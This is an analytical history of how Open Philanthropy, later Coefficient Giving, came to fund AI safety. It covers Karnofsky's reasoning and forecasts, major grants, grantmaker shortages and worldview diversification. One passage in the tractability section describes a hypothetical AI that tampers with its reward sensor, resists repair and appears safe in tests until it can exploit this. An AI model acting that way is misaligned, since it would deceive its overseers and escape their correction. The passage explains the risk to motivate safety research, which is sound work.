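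GiveWell Labs was meanwhile choosing causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. In January 2014 it began a "shallow investigation" of AI, a brief look to decide whether the subject deserved more research. Staff interviewed three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. By June, Karnofsky guessed that the field was inactive even though action might well be useful, and he hoped to make AI a priority if this proved right.

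Later that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how people might lose control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. In one of its examples, a machine running a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. The machine understands what people want, but its goal doesn't include providing it.

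Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew a great deal of positive attention, and Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, publicly agreed that giving machines the right goals was a problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which is evidence against the idea that those colleagues had long known why the points were wrong. None of the critics he read used his distinction between tools and agents, and many attacked a different idea, that machines would become conscious and resentful.

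*Superintelligence* influenced the decision mainly through its reception. Karnofsky had found much the same arguments unpersuasive for years, but took them more seriously once he saw that the experts had no good reply.

### The 2015 conference and Musk's $10 million

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard that the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the conference, which took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. An open letter followed, in which many prominent AI researchers called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial".

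According to Open Philanthropy's record of Karnofsky's views, the conference caused another major shift in his thinking, because reports from it contained no sign of the hidden counterarguments he had expected. He didn't read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, since its wording was very broad.

Open Philanthropy's written assessment of the letter is less convincing. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its published investigation, says that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, this was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, it says, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern because the people best placed to examine the risk were neglecting it. By this reasoning, the letter could hardly have reduced anyone's concern. A detailed rebuttal from the researchers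 could have, and Open Philanthropy had spent more than a year looking for one.

Around the time of the conference, Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers. This was a large sum for the field. MIRI had raised about $1.24 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had an annual budget of about $1 million. About 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. The response showed that many capable researchers would work on these problems if somebody paid them, but it isn't a reliable measure of how worried they were, because academics often adapt their plans to the funding available.

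Open Philanthropy studied the applications and decided to add its own money. Musk remained the majority funder of the programme, which was to run for three years. A panel of experts chose the grantees. Karnofsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have taken part if non-technical staff had chosen them.

Musk's gift also made Karnofsky wonder whether he was too late. If the events that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, AI risk would stop being neglected. Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey who was working on the problem and who was funding that work. Meanwhile, Karnofsky was changing his mind about how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

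### The case in May 2016

Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016 that AI would be a major priority that year. Its case rested mainly on a forecast of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

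A change that large is hard to recognise while it is happening, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system would count if it met any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
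- It was itself the main driver of such a change, as a very advanced system of surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky consulted surveys of AI researchers but put little weight on them, because most respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff. In the survey he considered most useful, respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 10% chance was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He found comparisons between the power of computers and that of the human brain even less informative.

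Karnofsky relied mainly on detailed discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three young researchers. They and three colleagues listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not, and looked for lines of research that might close each gap. The list was not especially long, and many of the problems seemed likely to have overlapping solutions. Recent progress also suggested that the gaps might be closed. Deep learning, a general method of fitting very complex models to data, had cut the error rate in a standard image recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. It had also helped a program beat one of the world's top players at Go. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. The combined estimates of the researchers who worked on the list came to 10% or more.

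This is a weak basis for a forecast. The three advisers were friends Karnofsky had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He also said he couldn't share most of the conversations behind the estimate and didn't expect to convince outsiders.

He answered the charge that he had fallen for Pascal's Mugging after all by arguing that an estimate has some value if the investigation behind it could have produced a different number. His estimate would have been much lower if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had been more pessimistic. He also gave examples of events he thought less likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, which he gave a chance of 5% or less.

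#### Importance

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but he worried about two kinds of global catastrophe. In *misuse*, a government, a terrorist group or somebody else seeking power uses AI to do enormous damage. In *accidents*, a capable system pursues a badly specified goal in ways its designers didn't foresee. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely because people would take precautions, though he noted that the researchers he talked to disagreed widely about it. He gave unemployment and inequality a lower priority because they would probably develop gradually and other people were already working on them.

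Karnofsky compared AI with other causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In American policy, Open Philanthropy had looked at reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If AI has a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years, its importance has to be divided by ten, or by a hundred if the chance is 1%. Karnofsky judged that the stakes were more than large enough to make up for dividing by ten. This argument is sensitive to the probability that a philanthropist can change the outcome, which is not part of the 10% and which he considered under tractability.

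#### Neglectedness

Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI, but very little of the money went to reducing its risks. The few organisations that specialised in the risks had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, who had few professional incentives to take an interest. Musk was now putting his time and money into OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale, and he said that interested governments were heavily constrained.

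#### Tractability

For years, his biggest reservation had been that transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away, and that researchers might spend decades on methods that turned out to have nothing to do with it. His view shifted partly because the forecast gave some chance that AI would arrive soon, and early work was most likely to be relevant in that case. He had also learned of technical problems that people could already study.

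One of these concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. The AI company DeepMind had used it to build a program that learned to play Atari games, with the score as the reward. Inside a game, the program can raise its score only by playing better. A much more capable system with access to the wider world might find that it could tamper with the sensor that records its reward and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. Such a system might look safe in every test until it knew enough about the world to discover this. Researchers could start looking for designs that avoid the problem before such a system existed.

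Karnofsky also argued that even if the early research was useless, paying for it would increase the number of technically trained people who had thought about the risks. He found the case for tractability weaker than the cases for importance and neglectedness, but thought those two made up for it.

### A bet of staff time

Open Philanthropy called the decision a "bet", in which it was risking mainly the time of senior staff. In 2016 it was shorter of staff than of money. Karnofsky normally preferred causes where good projects were ready for funding, and he saw few of them in AI. He thought it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large grants, though the first came sooner than that suggests. For that year, it planned to talk to researchers, identify the most important technical problems, and study how philanthropists had helped other fields grow. After about a year, he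 would review whether the time had been well spent.

Funding AI safety fits what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed on a very large scale. AI was also only one of several causes Open Philanthropy funded, because it had decided on principle not to put all its money behind a single best guess.

Before the announcement, Open Philanthropy sought out researchers it didn't already know, particularly sceptics. It asked 35 of them to talk and had 25 conversations, about three-quarters with senior people at companies or tenure-track academics. Most hadn't spent much time on the question, and they seemed broadly supportive. Karnofsky said the conversations made his team slightly more positive. They were weak evidence, because a few well-known researchers who might have been strongly sceptical declined to talk.

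He said openly that he thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already led to exaggerated media stories, which could bring on regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. AI researchers who feared such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. A funder could also discredit the field by backing research that leading scientists thought pointless. He therefore wanted technical experts closely involved, and planned to ask for a lot of advice before making any major grant.

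Other reservations were about whether the case was right. Serious accidents might prove easy to prevent. The big AI laboratories might do all the necessary work without a philanthropist's help. Karnofsky also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced one another's views.

### What changed his mind

Open Philanthropy's September 2016 account allows a closer look at this last worry, because in it Karnofsky tries to say how much arguments, AI researchers and effective altruists each influenced him.

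The main argument he revised was about tools and agents. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect, but his idea of a safe tool relied on people being able to see how it had reached its answer. In 2012 he had known that both developments were possible but had thought them unlikely.

He gives more weight to what he learned from and about researchers. In 2012 he had believed that the relevant experts existed and disagreed with the Institute. By early 2015 he believed there were none, because the question combined technical and social issues and belonged to no branch of computer science. Nobody he knew of had thought about it more than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. This removed his strongest reason for doubt but didn't give him a strong reason for belief, since the views of experts who haven't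 studied a danger can't be counted as evidence for or against it.

The influence of effective altruists is the hardest to measure. At first he found them interesting to talk to but unaccomplished, overambitious and too fond of abstract arguments. He later concluded that some of them had studied their subjects in great depth, and that their arguments usually relied on probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, not the infinitesimal ones he had expected. MIRI had also become better organised. As his opinion of the community rose, he became more inclined to trust its arguments about AI.

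Karnofsky's reasoning was somewhat circular, since a major reason for his higher opinion of the community was that it had recognized the importance of AI risk early. He had some outside support for this belief, because he thought AI researchers in general had also come to take the subject more seriously. But he had met his closest technical advisers through effective altruism, so their forecast wasn't independent of the community's views. He was also sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky considered the change in his social circle a relatively minor factor, though people are not usually good judges of such influences.

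A broader change in Karnofsky's outlook made this easier. When he started GiveWell, he believed that people achieve things mainly by trying something, seeing what happens, and adjusting. Work on a danger decades away offers almost no feedback of this kind. Then GiveWell Labs examined 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many were impressive and had turned out close to the original plan. He also read about thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned from simple principles to positions far ahead of his time, such as equal rights for women. Karnofsky still thought that feedback was valuable and that GiveWell's top charities were a very reasonable choice for donors with little time, but he no longer thought that a project without feedback was bound to fail.

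### The forecast ten years on

Karnofsky's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and transformative AI has not yet arrived by either of his definitions. If it hasn't arrived by then, that won't show he was wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. His more specific expectations are easier to check.

Karnofsky was right that a few general methods might be enough for rapid progress on many tasks at once. The same kind of model now writes essays, translates, programs and proves theorems. He had warned that learning from unlabelled data might be very hard and slow progress dramatically, but AI companies have since trained their language models largely on unlabelled text. This supports the reasoning behind his figure of 10% over the common view in 2016 that each skill would need its own breakthrough, though it doesn't validate the figure itself.

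The breach of Hugging Face is an early example of the kind of accident he described, in that capable systems did harm their developers hadn't intended. It was far from a global catastrophe, and his guess that catastrophic accidents are fairly unlikely remains untested.

One of his fears about neglectedness came partly true, because AI companies now employ their own safety researchers. But OpenAI's decision to bring in Redwood Research after the breach suggests that these researchers haven't made philanthropy unnecessary. No comparable private funder replaced Musk for years, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving still supplied most of the effective altruist funding for AI safety.

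The record on tractability is mixed. If Coefficient Giving is right that more capable models make safety experiments more productive, a dollar spent on experiments in 2016 bought less than one spent now. The 2015 investigation had included a similar concern, that people might do the most important work only once the danger was close, making the early efforts redundant. Karnofsky's fallback, training people and building institutions, is less exposed to this problem because researchers who entered the field early could move on to better experiments when they became possible.

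## Finding grants to make

When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, it had more money than projects to spend it on. Few researchers worked on the risks, few organisations employed them, and Open Philanthropy had few staff who could tell a good project from a bad one. These shortages limited AI safety's share of the budget for years, no matter how highly the funder rated the cause.

Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that a lack of talent and "strategic clarity" limited the work at first. His colleagues therefore paid mainly for training and for young research centres, and left grantees free to explore different approaches.

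In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge, explained why it was difficult to find grants to make. For technical research on alignment, university departments already employed people with the right skills. But students needed professors to supervise them, professors needed interested students, and both needed workshops where they could compare ideas, so a funder had to pay for all of these at once. For strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do as very powerful AI approaches, no academic discipline trained people in the required combination of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning. Dewey said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", and its grants in strategy were scattered and experimental.

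The technical grants also took a lot of time. Open Philanthropy's research interests were unusual and hard to explain, so Dewey's team had long conversations with professors and students about what they might work on. Open Philanthropy gave some professors planning grants so they would have time for these conversations.

Few people were available to do this work. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy had concentrated on making more grants in 2016 and that its team had "expanded little". At an event in June 2017, he said Open Philanthropy would build the best organisation it could around its current level of giving before attempting another big increase (transcript in Open Philanthropy, 2017).

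### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy responded to the uncertainty with *hits-based giving*, accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Venture capitalists invest on the same principle. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to save 200 lives and another has a 5% chance of saving 4,000. Both save 200 lives on average, so a funder who cares only about the average should be indifferent between them. If the second grant had a 5% chance of saving 5,000 lives, the funder should prefer it, because it would save 250 on average.

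Karnofsky thought the history of philanthropy favoured such gambles. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and one success on that scale could make up for many failures.

GiveWell wants strong evidence that a programme works, but a hits-based funder will fund a project without it, relying on the judgement of somebody who knows the field deeply. Good evidence takes time and money to produce, and a project that has it has often found other backers already. Relying on judgement makes skilled staff even more important, and they were especially hard to find in AI safety.

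It is also hard to tell whether hits-based giving is working. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to get it done. He described an approach in which 90% of grants have no impact, whereas Open Philanthropy had made the weaker claim that it was willing to support a project more than 90% likely to fail. His question was still a good one, because a funder who expects most grants to fail can't learn much from a run of failures and needs a count of the successes.

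### Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley

In August 2016, three months after announcing its new priority, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Russell was a safe choice by the standards of hits-based giving, since Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of his seniority who was more focused on the risks it was worried about.

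The centre's existence depended on the grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Russell had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but most of that money already had a use, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the decision because it was months away and competition was strong.

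It hoped the centre would draw researchers into the subject and make AI safety an accepted part of computer science. Its study of how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. It also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

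The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, much less than Russell thought he could use. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. So a lack of places to send money doesn't fully explain why the early totals were small. Open Philanthropy also chose to start cautiously. In January 2021 it recommended a renewal. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, updated in 2024, lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, slightly more than double the original grant.

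### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, more than five times what it had given Russell's centre. OpenAI was then a non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems.

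According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Open Philanthropy expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over the outcome than an organisation that only studied the risks. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship with such a laboratory would help it respond to whatever happened. It worried less than usual about the size of the grant because OpenAI had plenty of other money.

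Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties mattered to the decision because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI, when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories that best met its criteria. It also talked to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations before deciding.

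Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that a hits-based funder shouldn't try too hard to avoid conflicts of interest, because barring friends from giving advice would exclude some of the people whose judgement he valued most. He wanted to disclose such ties to decision-makers and seek out opposing views. This approach is reasonable when a friend recommends a stranger's project, but it is a weaker safeguard when the friend works for the organisation that will receive the money. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how often these conflicts arose in later grants.

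Critics objected almost immediately. Hoffman (2017) put one complaint in its title, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. In the comments, one reader wrote that they knew of nobody who had taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed the subject than about those deciding a year later where to put resources for AI safety, who might be influenced by seeing that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI.

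The dispute grew as OpenAI became more important. In an interview excerpted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky said the grant was partly meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. Some effective altruists think the grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy ever made, while others think it was a serious mistake.

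The $30 million probably did little to speed up OpenAI, since the company had other backers. Hoffman's worry about reputation is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy wanted the partnership to make safety research more respectable, but it could also make OpenAI more attractive to people who cared about safety, whether or not the company deserved their trust. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter a great deal, but the company's later success can't settle the argument, because it makes any good influence from the board seat more valuable and any undeserved endorsement more harmful. A better test, which Open Philanthropy proposed in 2017, is whether the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

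### From five fellows to MATS

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000, less than 1% of the OpenAI grant, to the summer programme that became MATS. Berger cites MATS as a grantee that didn't look especially important at the start. By 2024 it was training more than 100 people a year. Berger's review of that year says one recent graduate had won a best paper award at a leading AI conference. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff, and Berger says its alumni are a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. He discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

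Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, so it can't show how often a small grant to a student project turns out this well. Its growth does show that the field no longer lacks people who want to enter it. At an admission rate of 4–7%, a cohort of 100 implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants. The field may still lack people who can lead a research team or found an organisation.

### What a grantmaker does with a proposal

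A grantmaker can help reshape a proposal as well as accept or reject it. She may ask the applicant to expand one part of the plan and drop another, suggest a role to hire for, or make the second half of the money depend on reaching a milestone. If she still likes the project, she has to persuade senior colleagues who know the area less well. Renewals can be quick, but some grantmakers use them to discuss strategy and help the grantee find staff.

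Creating a new organisation takes much longer. The grantmaker identifies something the field lacks, such as another specialist auditor of AI companies, then finds a founder and helps them get started. Berger writes that some of Coefficient Giving's best grants came about this way. There was nothing to fund until the grantmaker found a founder, and the resulting project was far better than the weakest ones that still received money. This approach can lead a funder to treat grantees as subcontractors for its own plans, which Berger warns his staff against.

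Coefficient Giving spends much less time on funding GiveWell's recommendations, because GiveWell's researchers find the programmes and check the evidence. Berger calls this *regranting*, which means giving money to another organisation that chooses the final recipients. He notes that the few big funders that move much more money per employee than Coefficient Giving tend to regrant more. He doubts that regranting saves much labour overall, since the other organisation's staff still have to do the work. But it frees Coefficient Giving from the limits of its own staff. Coefficient Giving had no intermediary of GiveWell's size in AI safety. Longview, for example, directed only about a seventh as much money as GiveWell in 2025.

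Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for technical AI safety averaged less than $800,000. In a single decision in July 2026, it added $825 million to its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations. Giving that much to technical AI safety would have taken more than 1,000 grants of the 2025 average size. When a funder suddenly has more money to give, this difference favours global health, even if the funder thinks both causes are equally good uses of the next dollar.

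### The 2025 call for proposals

In 2024 the technical AI safety team gave $46 million, roughly $25 million of it to projects developing better tests of what AI agents can do. Berger calls this a slow start. By early 2025, however, the team had concluded that the field was short of money and people, but no longer short of research ideas.

The team published a detailed request for proposals, an open invitation that lists the kinds of research a funder wants to support. It also changed its approval procedure to answer applicants faster. Funding for technical safety rose to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

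The number of capable researchers is unlikely to have more than tripled in a year, so some of the projects must have been possible earlier. Open Philanthropy's own capacity had probably been part of the problem. If the field lacked money while its largest funder had plenty, the funder was not finding or judging projects fast enough. But better models also made more projects worth doing, so the increase does not measure how much good work Open Philanthropy had been missing.

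Calls for proposals attract work that people already want to do, and may leave gaps where nobody applies. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team launched its first call in 2024, covering six subjects. By May 2026 the team had closed it so that staff could spend more time creating organisations.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012 and now leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, explained that decision in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often filled fewer posts than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people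 had applied.

The post was a job advertisement, and many readers were sceptical. One reader, an occasional temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Fund's temporary staff investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed so many specialists to do the same.

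Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It might want more of its funding to come from other donors.
- Its next project might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, before staff had time to look again.
- It might be waiting in the queue for an investigation.

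Only the last two are evidence of a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more of them wouldn't give an organisation the other donors it wants, or get a grant for a project below the bar. Muehlhauser's stronger reply was that new staff would spend most of their time on planning and finding founders, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly does. He admitted that founders are scarce too, but said that searching longer turns up more of them, often outside his staff's immediate networks.

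Another reader guessed that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and thought this should be manageable. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that what mattered was how many people could work in the field with funding. This is the right thing to count, but nobody knows the number. The reader was unconvinced and suggested that some grantmakers should perhaps do the research themselves.

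One applicant complained that organisations plead for more people and then reject almost everyone who applies. Muehlhauser said that recent graduates had done well as grantmakers on his team. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* responded that the ones he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. The organisations and the applicants may both be right, since a post can attract many bright applicants and still be hard to fill. Experienced managers seem to be the scarcest, and without them a team can take on only a few beginners. Coefficient Giving also competes for staff with AI companies, whose pay it doesn't plan to match.

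Manifund, an organisation that raises money for AI safety grants, offers an alternative to hiring by giving budgets to part-time "regrantors", who often work in the field and hear about projects early. Thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund argues that a well-connected person's first $100,000 of grants will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000.

Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 through four regrantors in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund was raising money when it made this argument, and it chose its examples after seeing which grants had succeeded. It is still plausible that part-time grantmakers are useful for finding small projects, because a new group may need someone to notice it more than it needs a long investigation. But the $2 million was small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget.

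### The large grants of 2026

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into starting organisations that could absorb more money later. By September Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion. It could do this with a limited staff partly because it was making much larger grants. According to Coefficient Giving, most of the grants over $20 million in the history of its global catastrophic risks portfolio date from the first part of 2026.

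The $160 million for Resolution was slightly more than the technical safety team had given in all of 2025. With the grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI, three investigations led to about $298 million in funding. Redwood and Epoch AI were existing grantees with records that staff could examine. Epoch AI is using its grant to roughly triple its capacity and start new work on the economics of AI.

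Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that it expects to turn down many good proposals. Large renewals don't remove this limit, because someone still has to find new organisations like Redwood. Coefficient Giving has therefore started Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, and it thinks many of them may now be working at leading AI companies. It had nearly 150 staff at the end of 2024 and aimed to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026.

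### Whether faster approval lowers quality

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. It has shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, and a grant now usually needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. One reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post asked why the organisation didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring. Another replied that, as far as they could tell, grantmakers across the field were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

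For many grants this is probably a good tradeoff. The funder may learn little from a long investigation of a familiar grantee, and could spend the time on a group still waiting. A longer investigation of MATS in 2019 might not have revealed its promise either, because it had almost no record to study. Hits-based giving also makes some bad grants acceptable, since a funder that never backs a failure is probably turning down too many risky projects that would have succeeded.

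This argument works best when a failed grant costs only money. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in AI, and critics of the OpenAI grant think it did harm. Before making that grant, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other organisations, yet people still disagree about the result. More time on the same kind of investigation might not have helped, but review by a sceptic with no ties to OpenAI might have. Requiring fewer approvals reduces the chance that such a person will see a proposal before the money goes out.

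Fast decisions may also favour people the grantmakers already know, because trust can take the place of checking. A funder can easily absorb the loss from a mistaken $250,000 grant to a student programme, but a mistaken $160 million grant would lose far more money and could also occupy many of the field's best researchers for years. It would make sense to keep the short procedure for renewals and small first grants, and to have an independent critic examine the largest grants.

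Berger says Coefficient Giving's grantmakers predict the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track those predictions, as Open Philanthropy did for Russell's centre. Coefficient Giving could therefore check whether the quality of its grants is falling by comparing how often grants approved under the old and new procedures meet their forecasts, though a two-year forecast made in the summer of 2026 can't be checked until 2028.

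## Dividing a budget between causes

Even if Open Philanthropy had found plenty of good AI safety grants in its early years, it would not have spent its whole budget on them. The rule that has done most to prevent this is *worldview diversification*, which Open Philanthropy explained in December 2016. It means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, instead of putting all of it behind the best guess. A *worldview* here is a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. One favours health charities with strong evidence behind them, another farm animals, and another preventing global catastrophes.

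### The case for a single best guess

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) begins with the case against his own policy. A funder with perfect information would probably find that some kinds of giving do far more good than others. The choice between helping hens and helping people, for example, depends mostly on how much a hen's suffering matters. By his rough figures, campaigns for hens do at least 100 times as much good per dollar as bed nets even if a person counts 100 times as much as a hen, but they do no good if hens don't count. The two causes would do about the same good per dollar only if the right value for a hen fell in a narrow range, and there is no reason to expect that.

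When the differences are this large, even a small chance of being right can decide where the money goes. If a worldview has a 1% chance of being correct, and grants based on it would then do 10,000 times as much good as other grants, they would still do about 100 times as much good on average. Supporters of AI safety can make this argument too, because a catastrophe that ended civilization would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

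Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to aim for the most good on average and accept a high risk of failure, because a foundation does not go bankrupt if its grants achieve nothing. He didn't think philanthropists shared investors' reason for diversifying, which is that losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. He therefore needed other reasons to divide the budget between causes.

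### Reasons to spread the money

One reason was that he didn't trust the enormous multiples. Each worldview has intelligent opponents who know the arguments for it, and Karnofsky could imagine any of several worldviews becoming his own favourite after more thought. Some *long-termists*, who judge grants mainly by their effect on the long-run future of civilization, say their view is the best bet even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for it are wrong. Karnofsky noticed that this reasoning leaves them no realistic chance of changing their minds. Overall, he thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value". He accepted that if one were orders of magnitude better than the rest, the expected-value case for spreading the budget would probably fail.

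Another reason was *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further dollar given to a cause achieves less than the one before. Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field like AI safety, help the field grow and attract other donors. Beyond that, he guessed, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* repeats this estimate. Cash transfers to poor people were an exception, because a funder can give away a great deal before further transfers become less useful.

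Karnofsky also appealed to fairness. He imagined people with different values deciding how to use money before any of them knew who would be rich, an arrangement philosophers call a veil of ignorance. He thought they would agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more money than the others should support each person's most important cause up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would then do half as much good by her own standards as she could have, while the others would gain enormously.

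Suppose ten people make this agreement and each is equally likely to be rich. Without it, each has a one in ten chance of seeing two units of good done by their own standards, which is 0.2 units on average. With it, each is certain of one unit, so all ten should sign. But nobody actually made such an agreement, and Open Philanthropy's donors already knew they were rich when they considered the question. The argument will persuade only people who think a fair hypothetical agreement is binding.

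The remaining reasons are more practical. It takes years to hire staff, learn a field and find grantees. Karnofsky thought that in ten years, a worldview he would not have picked in 2016 might look much stronger than the others. A funder that already worked on several causes could then quickly expand its work on the right one. AI safety has since benefited, because the largest grants of 2026 included renewals for groups Coefficient Giving already knew, such as Redwood Research.

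Working on several causes also makes an adviser useful to more donors. Karnofsky believed that many people shared his basic values but would disagree about, say, whether to fund scientific research or pandemic prevention. If Open Philanthropy worked only on its favourite cause, it would have little to offer them. This has turned out to matter, since in 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. But this is a reason to keep expertise in many causes, which a funder can do without giving them all a large share of its money.

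Karnofsky listed several smaller benefits. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another. Journalists who see grants for health as well as for AI are less likely to suspect strange motives. A funder that backs ten long shots also learns more about its own judgement than one that backs only one, because it can reasonably hope for at least one success. He thought that a person giving $100 or even $100,000 a year should not follow the rule, and neither should anybody who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

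### Ten worldviews and one budget

A footnote to the EA Forum copy of *Worldview Diversification* gives a numerical example. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a funder has enough money to bring each of them to the point where returns start to diminish steeply. Spending that amount on the best one achieves five units of good, and spending it on any of the other nine achieves one. If the funder puts everything into the best one, it spends ten times as much there but achieves only twice as much, which is 10 units. An even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, so it does more good even though the funder knows which worldview is best.

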